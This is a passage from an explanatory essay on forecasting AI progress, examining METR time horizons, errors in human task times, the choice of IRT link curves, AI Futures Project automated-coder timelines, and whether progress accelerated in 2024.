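It also weakens one attraction of human time, that an outside unit seemed to settle how far apart abilities are, which test results leave open. Clock time does fix the difference between 3 minutes and 30 minutes, but the spacing of the abilities in METR's plot still comes largely from the assumed logistic curve, as it does in the Epoch index.

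Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their model does not use release dates, so the rise over time comes from the test results.

### Tasks longer than 30 hours

Nguyen and Fithian used data in which the longest tasks take people about 30 hours. They see no reason to expect the roughly straight line found so far to continue for longer tasks. The curve could have another flat stretch or become unusually steep, and checks that assume a straight line would not reveal either.

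Suppose the ability of the best systems rises steadily, at a rate that has doubled the time horizon every four months. If each doubling of task length between one week and one month adds half as much difficulty as earlier doublings did, the time horizon will double every two months in that range. If each adds twice as much, the time horizon will double every eight months. Progress would seem to speed up or slow down suddenly, although the systems were improving at the same pace as before.

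So a forecast that extends the trend to months of work depends on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured at those lengths. The longer tasks in METR's November update are the right kind of evidence about that shape, if their human completion times are accurate.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data and includes the uncertainty in these times when estimating the time horizons and their trend. The times are uncertain because each task had few attempts, METR leaves out the failed ones, and some tasks had no successful attempts.

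The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less stable, and their confidence intervals widened by 14%. Errors that all go in the same direction matter much more than random errors, which partly cancel. If the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the time horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. A time horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

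Such an error leaves the slope of the trend unchanged, because multiplying every human time by the same number moves every system up or down by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. But it does shift the date at which systems reach a given time horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every 131 days the date moves by about five months.

Leaving out failed attempts makes the human times too short. Suppose four engineers try a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in four, and the other two give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. If the two who gave up would have needed at least eight hours each, the geometric mean for all four is at least 4.8 hours. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

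METR may also have used stronger engineers for the harder tasks. This bias could change the doubling time, but the reanalysis could not test for it. Suppose METR's times are right for 4-minute tasks, but an ordinary engineer would need 16 hours for the tasks METR lists as 8 hours. The increase from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would then be 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9, so the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than METR's. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

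### Work where human time is a poor guide

Almost all of this evidence comes from software tasks. METR tried the method in other fields in 2025, in a study by Kwa and Cheng that Nguyen and Fithian cite. On questions about videos, human time correlated only weakly with AI success, and METR doubted that the time horizon was a sound measure there. A likely reason is that people spend much of their time watching the video. Even a trivial question about an hour-long film takes a person at least an hour if the answer comes at the end.

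Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted AI success poorly on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This matters more for employment forecasts than the result on videos, because it covers the kind of work those forecasts are about. When human time is such a poor predictor, one can still calculate a 50% point, but it is of little use for determining which tasks a system can do.

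A single scale of difficulty may still be useful in these fields, even though human time predicts AI performance poorly. Tasks might rank in much the same order of difficulty for different AI systems, even if that order is unrelated to how long the tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that for robots, too, some other property of the task may be a better unit than human time. A person can pick up an egg in a second or two, but it is difficult to build a machine that can do it.

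Real software and research work also differs from METR's tasks. Naam used the Epoch index to estimate an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best system on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score the result.

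Part of such a gap could come from requests that no one could fulfil as stated. If a system has a 50% time horizon of ten hours and, as before, its odds of success halve with each doubling of length, its 80% time horizon is two and a half hours. If 15% of requests at every length are impossible, the system must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts its 80% time horizon to about 38 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, no system can have an 80% time horizon.

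## From hours to years: forecasting automated coding from time horizons

METR has tested AI systems on tasks that take people from seconds to days. Forecasters have extrapolated from the results to predict when an AI system will be able to replace every programmer at the company that built it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed of these forecasts. Such forecasts depend on extending the trend in the time horizon for years and on guessing how long the time horizon must be before programmers become unnecessary.

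### How long is long enough

The first of these forecasts, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would do programming tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead used a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, which can do the work of the whole programming staff. A company that had one would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI for programming.

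Eli Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would have to succeed 80% of the time at real programming projects that take people six months. Lifland put the equivalent requirement on METR's tasks at ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. The second figure is higher partly because real projects often lack the clear feedback that METR's tasks provide. METR's engineers were also usually new to the code, which lengthened the human times. On METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as people who knew the code.

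Nikola Jurkovic's central guess for the same tasks was only a month and a half. By METR's method, people have a time horizon of about 90 minutes, because they also fail more often as tasks get longer. An AI system might therefore do better than people at many programming tasks even while its time horizon seems short.

By the end of 2025 the project's central threshold was about 125 working years, or 250,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, so the threshold was about 8,000 times as long as anything measured. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works on the forecasts, used three years instead. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Going from one year to 125 takes seven doublings, which would take about two and a half years at recent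 rates.

The December 2025 model relates the time horizon to "effective compute" rather than directly to calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would need to train an equally good system with today's methods. Extending that relationship to the threshold gives the effective compute an automated coder requires. The model then estimates when a leading company will reach that level, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's own contribution to research.

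### From 12 hours to 125 years

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the shape of the trend. It starts in February 2026 with a time horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, and assumes that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. A horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) is then 3.8 doublings away, and a horizon of 125 years is 14.3.

Now suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Growth of this kind, in which the doublings keep getting faster, is called superexponential. The first doubling takes 4.3 months, the second 3.9 and the third 3.5. The time needed for n doublings is

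4.3 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 = 43 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 43 months. The time horizon becomes infinite in September 2029.

Lifland and Jurkovic used this 10% rule in their forecast. Lifland gave it a 45% chance, gave a constant doubling time another 45%, and gave the remaining 10% to doublings that each take 10% longer than the last. The table shows the number of months from February 2026 under each assumption.

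| Time horizon | Constant doublings | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 16 | 14 | 19 |
| 1 year | 32 | 23 | 44 |
| 10 years | 46 | 29 | 76 |
| 125 years | 62 | 34 | 126 |
| 1,200 years | 76 | 36 | 187 |

The choice of curve changes the forecast date for a one-month time horizon by at most five months, but for a 125-year horizon by more than seven years. The choice of threshold matters much less if the doublings speed up, since the dates for 10-year and 1,200-year horizons are then seven months apart, compared with 30 months with a constant doubling time.

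The dates also depend on the starting time horizon. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the constant trend, starting from the bottom of that interval would move every date five months later, and starting from the top would move them almost 11 months earlier.

### How a prediction interval widens

Forecasters can do better than a single date by calculating a prediction interval, a range that should contain a new observation with a stated probability, usually 95%. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, measured in doublings, against release date. At a future date x₀, the interval extends above and below the line by

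t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S)

Here s is the typical scatter of systems around the line, n is the number of systems, x̄ is their average release date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from x̄. The multiplier t is a little over 2 for a 95% interval with about a dozen systems.

The 1 under the root covers the new system's scatter around the line, which would remain even if the analyst knew the line perfectly. The 1/n covers uncertainty about the line's height. The last term covers uncertainty about its slope, and it grows with distance from the data because an error in slope shifts the prediction more the further the line is extended.

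Suppose the data cover 13 systems, one released every two months over two years, with a scatter of half a doubling and a fitted doubling time of 4.3 months. For a system released on the last date in the data, the prediction interval runs from the predicted time horizon divided by 2.4 to the predicted time horizon multiplied by 2.4. The factor rises to 3.1 for a system released 16 months after that date, and to 9.4 for one released 62 months after it.

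By the same formula, the time horizon should reach one working month between 10 and 24 months after the last system, and 125 years between 50 and 79 months after it. The second forecast is surprisingly precise for an event five years away, given only two years of data.

### What the interval leaves out

The formula assumes that the straight line continues. If the doublings speed up by 10% each time, the time horizon reaches 125 years after 34 months. If they slow down by 10% each time, it gets there after 126 months. Both results fall well outside the range of 50 to 79 months.

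Early results do little to show which curve is right. By December 2026, ten months after the start, a constant doubling time implies a time horizon of 60 hours and a shrinking one implies 68 hours. These values are too close to tell apart when the interval for a single system is as wide as the one for Opus 4.6.

A more elaborate model can also have the wrong form. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 with typical parameter values. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI would have less effect on research before then. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments use. The remaining year came from revised parameter values, based partly on new data.

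The formula also ignores correlated errors. It treats each system's deviation from the line as independent, but METR tests all the systems on the same tasks. If a task rated at eight hours really takes people 16, every system that can do it gets too short a time horizon. Successive systems from one company also share much of their training. If errors come in groups of about three, 13 systems provide roughly as much information as four independent ones, and the uncertainty in the slope rises by about 70%.

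Forecasters also tend to fit the line to systems that set a record, and a system is more likely to set a record when measurement error inflates its estimate. Suppose three equally capable systems are released together, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest estimate will on average be about 34% too high. Estimates get noisier as the tests saturate, so this bias grows and makes the line steeper, whereas a constant bias would only raise it. If the standard deviation grows from half a doubling to a whole one over two years, the line will be about 8% too steep and start from too high a point. A forecast of 62 months for the 125-year threshold should then have been about 70.

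Something like this may have happened with Opus 4.6. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay about the faster recent trend, noticed that the model's 80% time horizon fitted a straight line through earlier systems, while its 50% time horizon jumped. One of them passed on a friend's suggestion that measurement noise had inflated the 50% figure.

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not establish the threshold at which programmers become replaceable. Kokotajlo acknowledges not knowing whether it is one month or 100 years.

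### Four curves through the same data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested the choice of curve. Moss fitted METR's data with a Bayesian IRT model that, like Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model, lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Moss tried four paths for the ability of AI systems over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve that bends upward, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-shaped curve that levels off.

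All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. Their forecasts for a 50% time horizon were very different:

| Path of ability | Reaches 1 month (95% interval) | Reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
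| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line's interval for when the time horizon reaches 125 years excludes the central dates given by both upward-bending curves. A forecaster who fitted only the straight line would have reported an interval just over two years wide, and would not have known that another curve, equally consistent with the data, put the event two and a half years earlier.

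The straight-line dates are 15 months later than those in the worked example, even though Moss also found a doubling time of 4.3 months. The dates are consistent with counting a month as 730 clock hours instead of 167 working hours, which would account for about nine months of the difference. A lower starting point probably explains the rest.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of Moss's curves would not fit the early years. The researcher expected a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law to fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the available data, and they differed even less in fit, although no smooth curve fit a visible bend around 2024 very well.

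### The dispute over 80% time horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on whether 80% is the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length or the average chance over all tasks of that length. Suppose a system has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty. Its chance might be 98% on an easier task of the same length and 20% on one that is harder by the same amount. Its average over the three is 66%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it.

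Moss distinguishes two 80% time horizons. The typical time horizon is the task length at which the system has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty. The marginal time horizon is the length at which its chance of success averages 80% over all tasks of that length, and it is shorter. At 50% the two coincide, since the chances on the easy, average and hard tasks would be 94%, 50% and 6%, which average 50%.

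The marginal version is more useful for a customer with varied tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported a time horizon of 15 minutes, while Moss got a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than a minute.

METR's researcher objected that METR had never calculated the typical version. METR fits its curve to the results of all the tasks at each length, both hard and easy, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and the 80% time horizon shorter. METR's figure for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, between Moss's typical figure of 110 minutes and marginal figure of 5 minutes. Moss conceded that METR's figure was not the typical one but doubted that it was the marginal one.

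A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss's definition but found marginal time horizons about twice as long as METR's in a separate Bayesian model. Moss thought the likely reason was that many of METR's human times are estimates. The statistician had heard that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement. Moss's model treats every human time as exact, so errors in the estimates look like real differences in difficulty, which shortens the marginal time horizon.

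The tenfold claim is therefore poorly supported, though the distinction behind it is sound. Switching from typical to marginal also has a limited effect on dates. It delays both the one-month and the 125-year thresholds by 20 months on Moss's straight line, and by less than a year on the quadratic curve.

### A forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 can nearly be checked, unlike forecasts of when time horizons will reach 125 years. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. At a little under two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Her 60% range was about 15 to 40 hours.

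When the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out weeks later, Cotra put more weight on the results on individual tasks. Among 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In March, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of roughly 40 hours in September is already at the edge of Cotra's January range, with three months of progress still to count. Starting from 12 hours in February, a constant doubling time of 4.3 months gives 37 hours for September, and the accelerating curve gives 39. Both are very close to the September figure, so it doesn't help choose between them. At the recent rate, the time horizon would reach roughly 80 hours by the end of December, short of Cotra's revised guess.

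The figure also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which AI systems completed software projects that would take people months to years and whose results a program could easily check. An AI system could have a time horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks and a much longer one on such projects.

### Must the time horizon become infinite?

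AI Futures Project argues that anyone who expects a future system to outperform people at programming tasks of every length must also expect the growth of time horizons to become superexponential at some point, either gradually or in a jump. Such a system's time horizon, in the ordinary sense, would have no upper limit, but a time horizon that doubles at a constant rate always stays finite.

Long tasks may also require little that shorter ones don't. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Cotra suggests that most software projects lasting many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, one might divide a large project into parts for others to do. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a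 two-month task.

However, METR's time horizon is based on a system's own success rate, without comparing it to people's. As long as that rate falls as tasks get longer, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time stays finite, as Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge. People, for example, have a time horizon of 90 minutes. An AI system could be better than every programmer at every task length and still have a finite time horizon by METR's definition, though possibly a very long one.

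The evidence so far does little to settle whether the time horizon is growing superexponentially. Moss tried a curve on which it becomes infinite at some date, but the data hardly moved the estimated date from the prior assumptions. The faster growth since 2024 fits an upward bend, but Kokotajlo leans against that reading because progress also sped up on other benchmarks, which have no reason to grow superexponentially. Developers had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, and Kokotajlo expected growth from this source to slow once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing power for training. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's figures for 2026 don't show one yet.

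A time horizon can become infinite without a sudden jump in ability if the difficulty added by each doubling of task length shrinks fast enough. In the example with shrinking doublings, if ability rises steadily, each doubling of task length adds 10% less difficulty than the last, so all the remaining doublings together add only ten times as much difficulty as the next one. After 43 months, ability has risen by that amount, and a system can do tasks of any length with a 50% success rate.

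The forecasts shift by years depending on which side of the dispute is right. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, a purely exponential trend delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, that trend delayed it only to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

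That note, by METR's Thomas Kwa, drops time horizons. Its model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It assumes that growth isn't superexponential and still predicts that AI will do 99% of the work by late 2032. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date. But the model shows that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require an infinite time horizon.

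### Speed-up and revenue as alternatives

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did so because nobody knows which finite time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and because people disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential.

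Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these guesses, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

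The threshold is much easier to interpret than 125 years of work, and the extrapolation covers about four doublings instead of 14. But the starting uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4 on average. With the other two guesses unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

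The growth rate also relies heavily on employees' self-reports. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. If employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, the growth rate is still roughly informative, but it will be too high if their enthusiasm has grown.

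The third measure is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

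Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods and became slightly more confident as a result. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the parameters for all three methods, and the methods share the same assumptions about future computing power and research. The authors mention that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing values.

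The central forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland's 80% interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070. That is far wider than any interval from a fitted line, because it includes uncertainty about the model and about whether progress will continue. Since August the forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

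### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier. They now focus on a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would fire all its human researchers to keep. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

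The main reason was a METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the estimate. METR used an internal index that combines many test results into one score, which had been rising by about 15 points a year and from October 2025 rose at about 29 points a year. METR put the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI.

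The AI Futures forecasters turned this into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI, which is what one gets by adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters. They then dated the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
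| Straight line through recent progress in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first method discards every simulation that disagrees with the new estimate and uses the rest for all later predictions. This is reasonable if the model is sound. It is riskier here because a result that was very unlikely under the model may mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues discuss this possibility without reaching a firm conclusion. Also requiring that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May moves the date later.

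Most of the methods use data from one company, and the size of the speed-up depends on how METR estimates the difficulty of the tests. With other assumptions about difficulty, the ratio of 1.9 could be from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the excess over 1, its contribution ranges from a speed-up of 8% to 150%. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

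## Did progress speed up in 2024? A dispute about units and tests

The Epoch index and METR's time horizon both seem to have risen faster since about 2024. A claim of acceleration requires an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts of what it measures.

The choice of units matters a lot for the time horizon. In minutes, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) is larger than the gain from zero to Opus 4.5, yet hardly anyone would say that this one upgrade exceeded all earlier progress in AI. The same upgrade is a little over one doubling. Anything that doubles at a constant rate accelerates when plotted in minutes, so the dispute about 2024 is over whether the doublings started coming faster.

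### The search for a bend

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of record-setting systems, with the lines meeting at whichever date gave the best fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was more than twice the first.

In the data from 2023 onward, the lines met in April 2024, and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of the slopes is 1.95, just below their threshold. When they included the sparse earlier data, they found a ratio of about 1.7, and the lines met in mid-2024.

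They also tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. In a typical setup, 600 systems came out over ten years, and each took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The systems' rate of improvement doubled at the start of 2027, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise rose from half that level to four times as much. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

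The method's weak point is false alarms. On synthetic data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm should raise someone's confidence in one from 50% to about 72%, or from 20% to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for closer study. The real data came close to triggering an alarm but didn't.

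The April date is also a little early, since the first reasoning model came out that September. This may be because two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought one, the best-fitting pair of lines would have to bend upward before it.

Time horizons also began to grow faster at about the same time. Ho and colleagues point out that METR's original study found a possible change in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, which is 1.75 times as fast. *METR Time Horizons* puts the later doubling time at about 3.5 months, or twice as fast. It treats the similar acceleration in the Epoch index as a sanity check, because METR's tasks cover only coding and the faster trend could be an artefact of that choice. The check is useful only if the same error could not have affected both measures.

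### How the curve sets the gaps

Both measures use a formula to turn test results into ability, and the link function in that formula fixes the gaps between scores. Suppose three systems, released a year apart, score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. The logistic curve is symmetrical. The complementary log-log curve rises gradually from 0% and reaches 100% abruptly, and the log-log curve does the reverse. A straight line is a fourth option. Taking the benchmark's slope as 1, they give these gains in ability:

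| Curve | Expected score at x | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 1 − e^(−e^x) | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Log-log | e^(−e^(−x)) | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |
| Straight line | x | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |

An analyst who uses the logistic curve would report that progress doubled in the second year. Another who uses the complementary log-log curve would report a 40% speed-up from the same three scores. Nobody can tell from the scores which analyst is right, because all four curves pass through them exactly.

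The choice of curve can even determine whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. If the scores had been 20%, 50% and 80%, progress would have been steady on the logistic curve. It would have slowed by about a quarter on the complementary log-log curve and sped up by about a third on the log-log curve.

More benchmarks help somewhat, because one shape of curve then has to fit all of them. But the logistic curve and the straight line fitted the scores that Ho and colleagues collected about equally well, so those scores were not enough to choose between them.

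For a trend over several years, however, the choice of curve probably matters much less than the table suggests. Each benchmark covers one stretch of the index. If the curve distorts every stretch in the same way, each benchmark still covers the same distance, and the distortion repeats without accumulating. A badly chosen curve could make one release look more impressive than the next, but it could hardly double the slope for two years running unless something about the benchmarks had changed.

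A cruder check replaces every index score with the system's rank, which discards the sizes of the gaps between scores. Scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97, so the two charts look much alike. But on a rank scale, the apparent pace of progress depends only on how often companies release new systems. A company that split one upgrade into ten small releases would make the ranks rise faster without making any extra progress. Since a scale this bad at measuring pace still correlates at about 0.97 with the index, a high correlation is poor evidence that the index has the spacing right.

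### When the tests change along with the systems

People write benchmarks to distinguish between the systems they have or expect to have soon. Around 2024 they produced a large number of new ones, mostly on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers were training reasoning models to have. A critic of the acceleration claim can therefore argue that the new tests produced some or all of the measured acceleration.

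This could happen through errors in the benchmarks' slopes, which the index estimates from the data to allow for some benchmarks being steeper than others. Benchmarks released since 2024 are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and about twice as steep when the slopes are estimated without regularization. Regularization pulls slopes towards zero, so it may understate the steepness of the newer tests.

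Suppose a benchmark's true slope is 2. A system then needs half a unit more ability to go from 50% to 73%. If the fitted slope is 1.5, the same improvement counts as two-thirds of a unit, a third too much. If that happened to every benchmark since 2024 and to none before, correcting it would lower the ratio of 1.95 to about 1.5. This is only a rough estimate, because slopes estimated without the penalty are noisier and some of the extra steepness could be noise.

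A change in the mix of skills tested can also make progress appear to speed up. In a hypothetical example, general ability is the average of reasoning and knowledge, and both improve by one unit a year until 2024. After that, reasoning improves by 1.5 units a year and knowledge by 0.5, so the average still rises by one. But if 80% of the newer tests are about reasoning, the measured gain is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 1.3 units a year. The chart shows a 30% acceleration entirely because the tests changed.

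Progress in reasoning did speed up in this example, but progress in general ability did not, at least with equal weights.

Something similar could have happened to the time horizon, because METR also joined easier tests to harder ones. Very short tasks from the SWAA collection make up roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks, and most of the rest are longer tasks from HCAST. When the share of tasks that the best systems complete is plotted over time, progress speeds up at about 25%, just where the short tasks run out.

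Longer tasks should separate systems more sharply, because differences in per-step reliability compound. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time. At 97.5% a step, it completes the task 60% of the time. The single-step score has risen by 2.5 points and the 20-step score by 24. Part of this difference arises because the single-step score is near its ceiling, but even in logistic units, which allow for this, the gain on the 20-step task is about 1.4 times as large.

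Fitting one curve to both kinds of task then forces a compromise on its slope. If one edits the results so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its estimated time horizon falls by about a quarter, because the best-fitting curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a further sign that METR's tasks do not get steadily harder as they get longer.

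The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real bend than it first appears, because both moved from older, shallower tests to newer, steeper ones as reasoning models arrived. This does not prove that the bend is an artefact.

### Stricter scales and looser ones

Educational testing offers two ways out, and both have a price.

The strict way is to use the Rasch model, which requires every question to have the same slope. One more unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every question. Similarly, one more Elo point multiplies the odds of winning by the same amount against every opponent. The Epoch index lacks this property. Five index points multiply the odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and about 2.9 on ARC-AGI.

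Building a Rasch version of the index would require finding or writing benchmarks with nearly equal slopes and discarding the others. The resulting scale would have real intervals, but in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Equal steps in those odds may not be equal steps in the ability to do research or write software, which is what people want to know about. The same kind of scale works well in chess because the ability to win games is what people want to measure.

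The loose way is Mokken scaling. Roughly speaking, it requires only that a more able test-taker never does worse on average, rather than that all tests follow a curve of the same shape. This is much more plausible for AI benchmarks, because some have faulty questions that keep scores below 100% or multiple-choice questions that keep them above zero. But Mokken scaling only ranks models, so it can support the claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, while the claim that progress sped up has no meaning on its scale.

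The Epoch index is a compromise. It lets benchmark slopes differ, which gives up the Rasch model's constant odds, but keeps a common curve, which determines its intervals. This is reasonable for ranking systems and for rough dating, but it is a weak basis for a dispute about whether the slope of progress changed by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

Test-makers have run into this problem when joining school tests from different grades into one scale, which is called vertical scaling. A nine-year-old and a thirteen-year-old can't usefully sit the same mathematics exam, so test-makers link the exams through questions that neighbouring grades share. The results depend heavily on the method. In the United States in the 1980s, older methods tended to show the gap between strong and weak pupils widening in higher grades, while IRT methods tended to show it narrowing. Nobody had an outside measure of learning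 to check which was right.

The content of school tests also shifts from arithmetic to algebra as pupils advance, much as AI benchmarks have shifted from commonsense questions to long programming tasks. Schools had better data, since a school test can have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of pupils. The Epoch index treats each of its about 40 benchmarks as one question, and most systems have been tested on fewer than half of them.

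The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has raised a deeper objection to psychological measurement in general. Laying two rods end to end shows directly that lengths add up, but nobody has a comparable operation for abilities. Michell argues that psychologists have mostly assumed that abilities come in amounts without testing it. In his view, whether they do is a question of fact, and a statistical model that outputs numbers doesn't answer it. If he is right, the problem with "capability rose by 0.69 units a year" may be more basic than imprecision, because capability might have only an order, with no amounts to measure.

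This argument is hard to refute, but it proves less than it might seem to. People often compare gaps roughly without a unit. Most would agree that the difference in how democratic North Korea and the United States are is larger than the difference between the United States and Iceland. A large enough change in the pace of AI progress would be visible in the same rough way, though a change by a factor of two on a contested scale might not be.

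### Checks against other data

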